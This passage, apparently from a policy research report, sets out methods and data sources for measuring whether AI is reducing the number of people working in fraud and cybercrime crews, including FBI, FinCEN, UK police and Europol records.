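Crews could shrink because of AI, because police raid large sites, or because it is cheaper to rent help than to employ it. AI should affect translators, chatters and coders much more than money mules or the couriers who collect cash or parcels. Police pressure gives crews a reason to cut all of these roles.

Researchers could therefore measure how many people work in each role for every €1 million stolen, before and after a new model comes out. Let *E* be the number in an exposed role such as chatting and *U* the number in a less exposed one such as carrying cash, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The change that remains after removing whatever affected both roles is

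*(E*<sub>1</sub> *÷ E*<sub>0</sub>*) ÷ (U*<sub>1</sub> *÷ U*<sub>0</sub>*)*

Suppose chatters fall from 80 to 40 and couriers from 20 to 16. The share of chatters remaining divided by the share of couriers remaining is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. If raids alone had reduced both roles by a fifth, 64 chatters would remain, so something else must explain the loss of the other 24.

A crew that has fewer chatters but still needs couriers may be using crime-as-a-service rather than AI, since replacing its chatters with a hired call shop would produce the same pattern. Researchers have to count hired labor as well as crew members to tell the two apart.

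| Explanation | Average crew | Crew's own chatters, relative to couriers | Own and hired chatters, relative to couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces chatters | Smaller | Fewer | Fewer |
| Raids split crews up | Smaller | Same | Same |
| Crews hire call shops | Smaller | Fewer | Same |
| AI raises output and the chatters stay | Same or larger | Fewer | Fewer |

Three of the four explanations predict smaller crews, so a falling headcount could not show which of them is correct. When AI raises output and the chatters stay, the crew needs more couriers to handle the extra money, so the ratio of chatters to couriers falls even though nobody has lost a job.

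Couriers and mules are an imperfect comparison group because AI can affect them indirectly. If chatbots bring in more victims, demand for mules rises, and their pay may rise too. If the fee for a mule rises from $200 to $260 while chatters still earn $1,000 a month, chatters' relative pay falls by 23 percent even though no chatter has been replaced. Conversely, AI-made identities could reduce the number of mules, which would hide a loss of chatters. Researchers should therefore look at numbers and pay together, and use burglars as a second comparison group.

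Burglary is a useful comparison for fraud only if police put similar pressure on both. Europol considers that police disrupted 73 percent of the fraud networks on its 2024 list and 65 percent of the property crime networks, compared with 86 percent of the human trafficking networks. These figures are rough because a network can drop off the list for other reasons, but they make burglary a better comparison for fraud than trafficking is.

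Comparing the same role across languages might work even better. Models write excellent German but are weaker in languages with little written material online. If AI replaces chatters, companies should stop hiring German speakers first and start cutting speakers of a smaller language only once models write it well. Two teams in the same building face the same raids and can rent the same services, so raids and rented services would not easily explain a difference between them. Researchers would still have to check that victims in both countries remained equally profitable.

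They should also publish their predictions before they see the data, stating which roles count as exposed, which model release they are testing, how long adoption should take and how large a change would matter. Otherwise they can easily find a pattern that is not there. With seven independent indicators and a 5 percent false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30 percent. If they test the seven indicators after each of three model releases, the chance rises to 66 percent.

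The expected delay between an AI tool's release and its effect is especially easy to adjust after seeing the data. Offenders did not begin writing code with AI on a large scale until January 2026, long after coding assistants became available. A researcher who looked for an effect one month after a release, then three, then twelve, would probably find one eventually.

### What authorities recorded by late 2026

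The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the largest official count of AI in fraud. It covers complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first edition to include an "AI Related" label. The label applied to 22,364 of about one million complaints, or 2.2 percent. Those complaints involved $893 million in losses, more than two-thirds of it from investment fraud.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI at all. The label could include a victim who bought a fake "AI trading" product from a seller who used no AI, and it would miss one who chatted with a bot for weeks without noticing. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realize AI may be involved.

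The undercount is probably very large. Only 6 percent of investment fraud complaints have the label. Yet most of the money lost to investment fraud went to cryptocurrency scams, which the FBI attributes largely to organizations in Southeast Asia, and all 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. The label is even less useful for intrusion. It appears on 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints, because victims see the encrypted files but rarely learn how the attackers made the software. If the number rises next year, growing awareness among victims could explain the entire increase.

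US banks have a label for a narrower category, fraud with deepfakes, which often involves false identity documents. Banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. In November 2024, FinCEN (2024) asked them to include a standard term in any report about deepfake fraud. The term was still on FinCEN's list in July 2026.

But the agency has made little public use of it. FinCEN (2025) published the number of reports in fiscal year 2024 that used some of its other terms, such as 1,250 for fraud with a pandemic tax credit. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in total and lists the deepfake alert, but gives no figure for the alert's term. Even if FinCEN published one, it would cover fake faces and documents but not chatbots that write to victims.

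British police have less data. When asked how many crimes involving AI it had investigated since 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland refused to answer because finding out would cost too much (PSNI, 2025). PSNI's *Generative AI* (2026) answers a simpler question with a text search of call-logging software, which found 48 entries. That count depends on the words callers used and operators typed, so it is a poor measure of how many offenders used AI.

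The government launched a national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales in June 2026. According to *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), it will include a "Policing AI Threat Hub" to lead the response to AI-enabled crime. The announcement promises tools for detecting deepfakes but does not mention a standard way to record offenders' use of AI.

Police can count AI crimes once they have a clear category for them, as they do in Japan. *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports 123 cases of AI-made sexual images of children in six months, up from 60 a year earlier. In those cases the AI-made image is the evidence. A fraud investigator can convict a suspect without asking whether a person or an AI wrote the messages, so a similar count for fraud would require police to look for AI deliberately.

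Rules that require organizations to report cyberattacks do not provide data on crew size either. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, for example, important companies and public bodies must report a serious incident within days and, about a month later, send a final report covering the damage, likely cause and response. Victims could add signs that an AI agent was involved, but they are poorly placed to know how many people were behind the attack.

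A 2025 report by Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute recommends an AI Crime Taskforce inside Britain's National Crime Agency to collect data from all UK police forces and log how criminal groups use AI, according to the university's summary, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. The report also calls for a Europol working group and for police intelligence to guide the testing of AI models. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reports that the National Crime Agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations.

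The proposed log could become the case record described above if it also included headcounts, hired services and cases without AI. A log of only AI cases would show how groups use AI but not whether they employ fewer people than groups that don't use it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment for policymakers, likewise finds that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in a publication also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, concludes that AI is making fraud and intrusion harder to attribute. If so, investigators will find it harder to count the people involved, just as a reliable count becomes more important.

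### Where to start

FinCEN could immediately publish the number of reports that use its deepfake term, because it holds the data and has released such figures before. The FBI could have investigators check a random sample of, say, 500 investment fraud complaints for AI use to estimate roughly how many cases the label misses. Both steps would help researchers decide which cases to compare, though neither would measure crew size.

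Forum researchers could start tracking pay now. They already hold collections such as CrimeBB, with posts from before ChatGPT, so they can build the baseline from old adverts. They would need to remove repeated posts and track adverts for couriers and mule recruiters as carefully as those for coders. Closed forums and Telegram channels are harder to access, and access often depends on security companies, which would have to share the adverts themselves as well as the totals.

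AI companies could start publishing the number of human instructions per victim for the campaigns they ban, without naming anyone or releasing the conversations. Outside researchers should be able to check a sample under confidentiality. To link these figures to crew size, a company and the police would have to match accounts to closed criminal cases, which would probably require a court order or a specific legal agreement.

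Trials with different team sizes need money, ethical approval and a simulated target, but no criminal data. AISI or a university could run a first round within months. Today's models will eventually be withdrawn, so researchers who wait may be unable to use them as a fixed baseline.

The case record will take longest, because researchers need permission from police and prosecutors to read the files. Leukfeldt and his colleagues obtained it for the Dutch cases. A pilot with about 50 closed cases could test whether two researchers who read the same file get the same headcount. Several countries would then have to contribute cases to reach 260 per period. Europol is well placed to organize this, since it already supports investigations in many countries.

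Researchers should calculate proceeds per head and the share of roles done by software from the same investigation files, because both depend on knowing who did what. They should begin with investigations from before 2023, because those files can't be replaced once data protection rules have required police to delete them.
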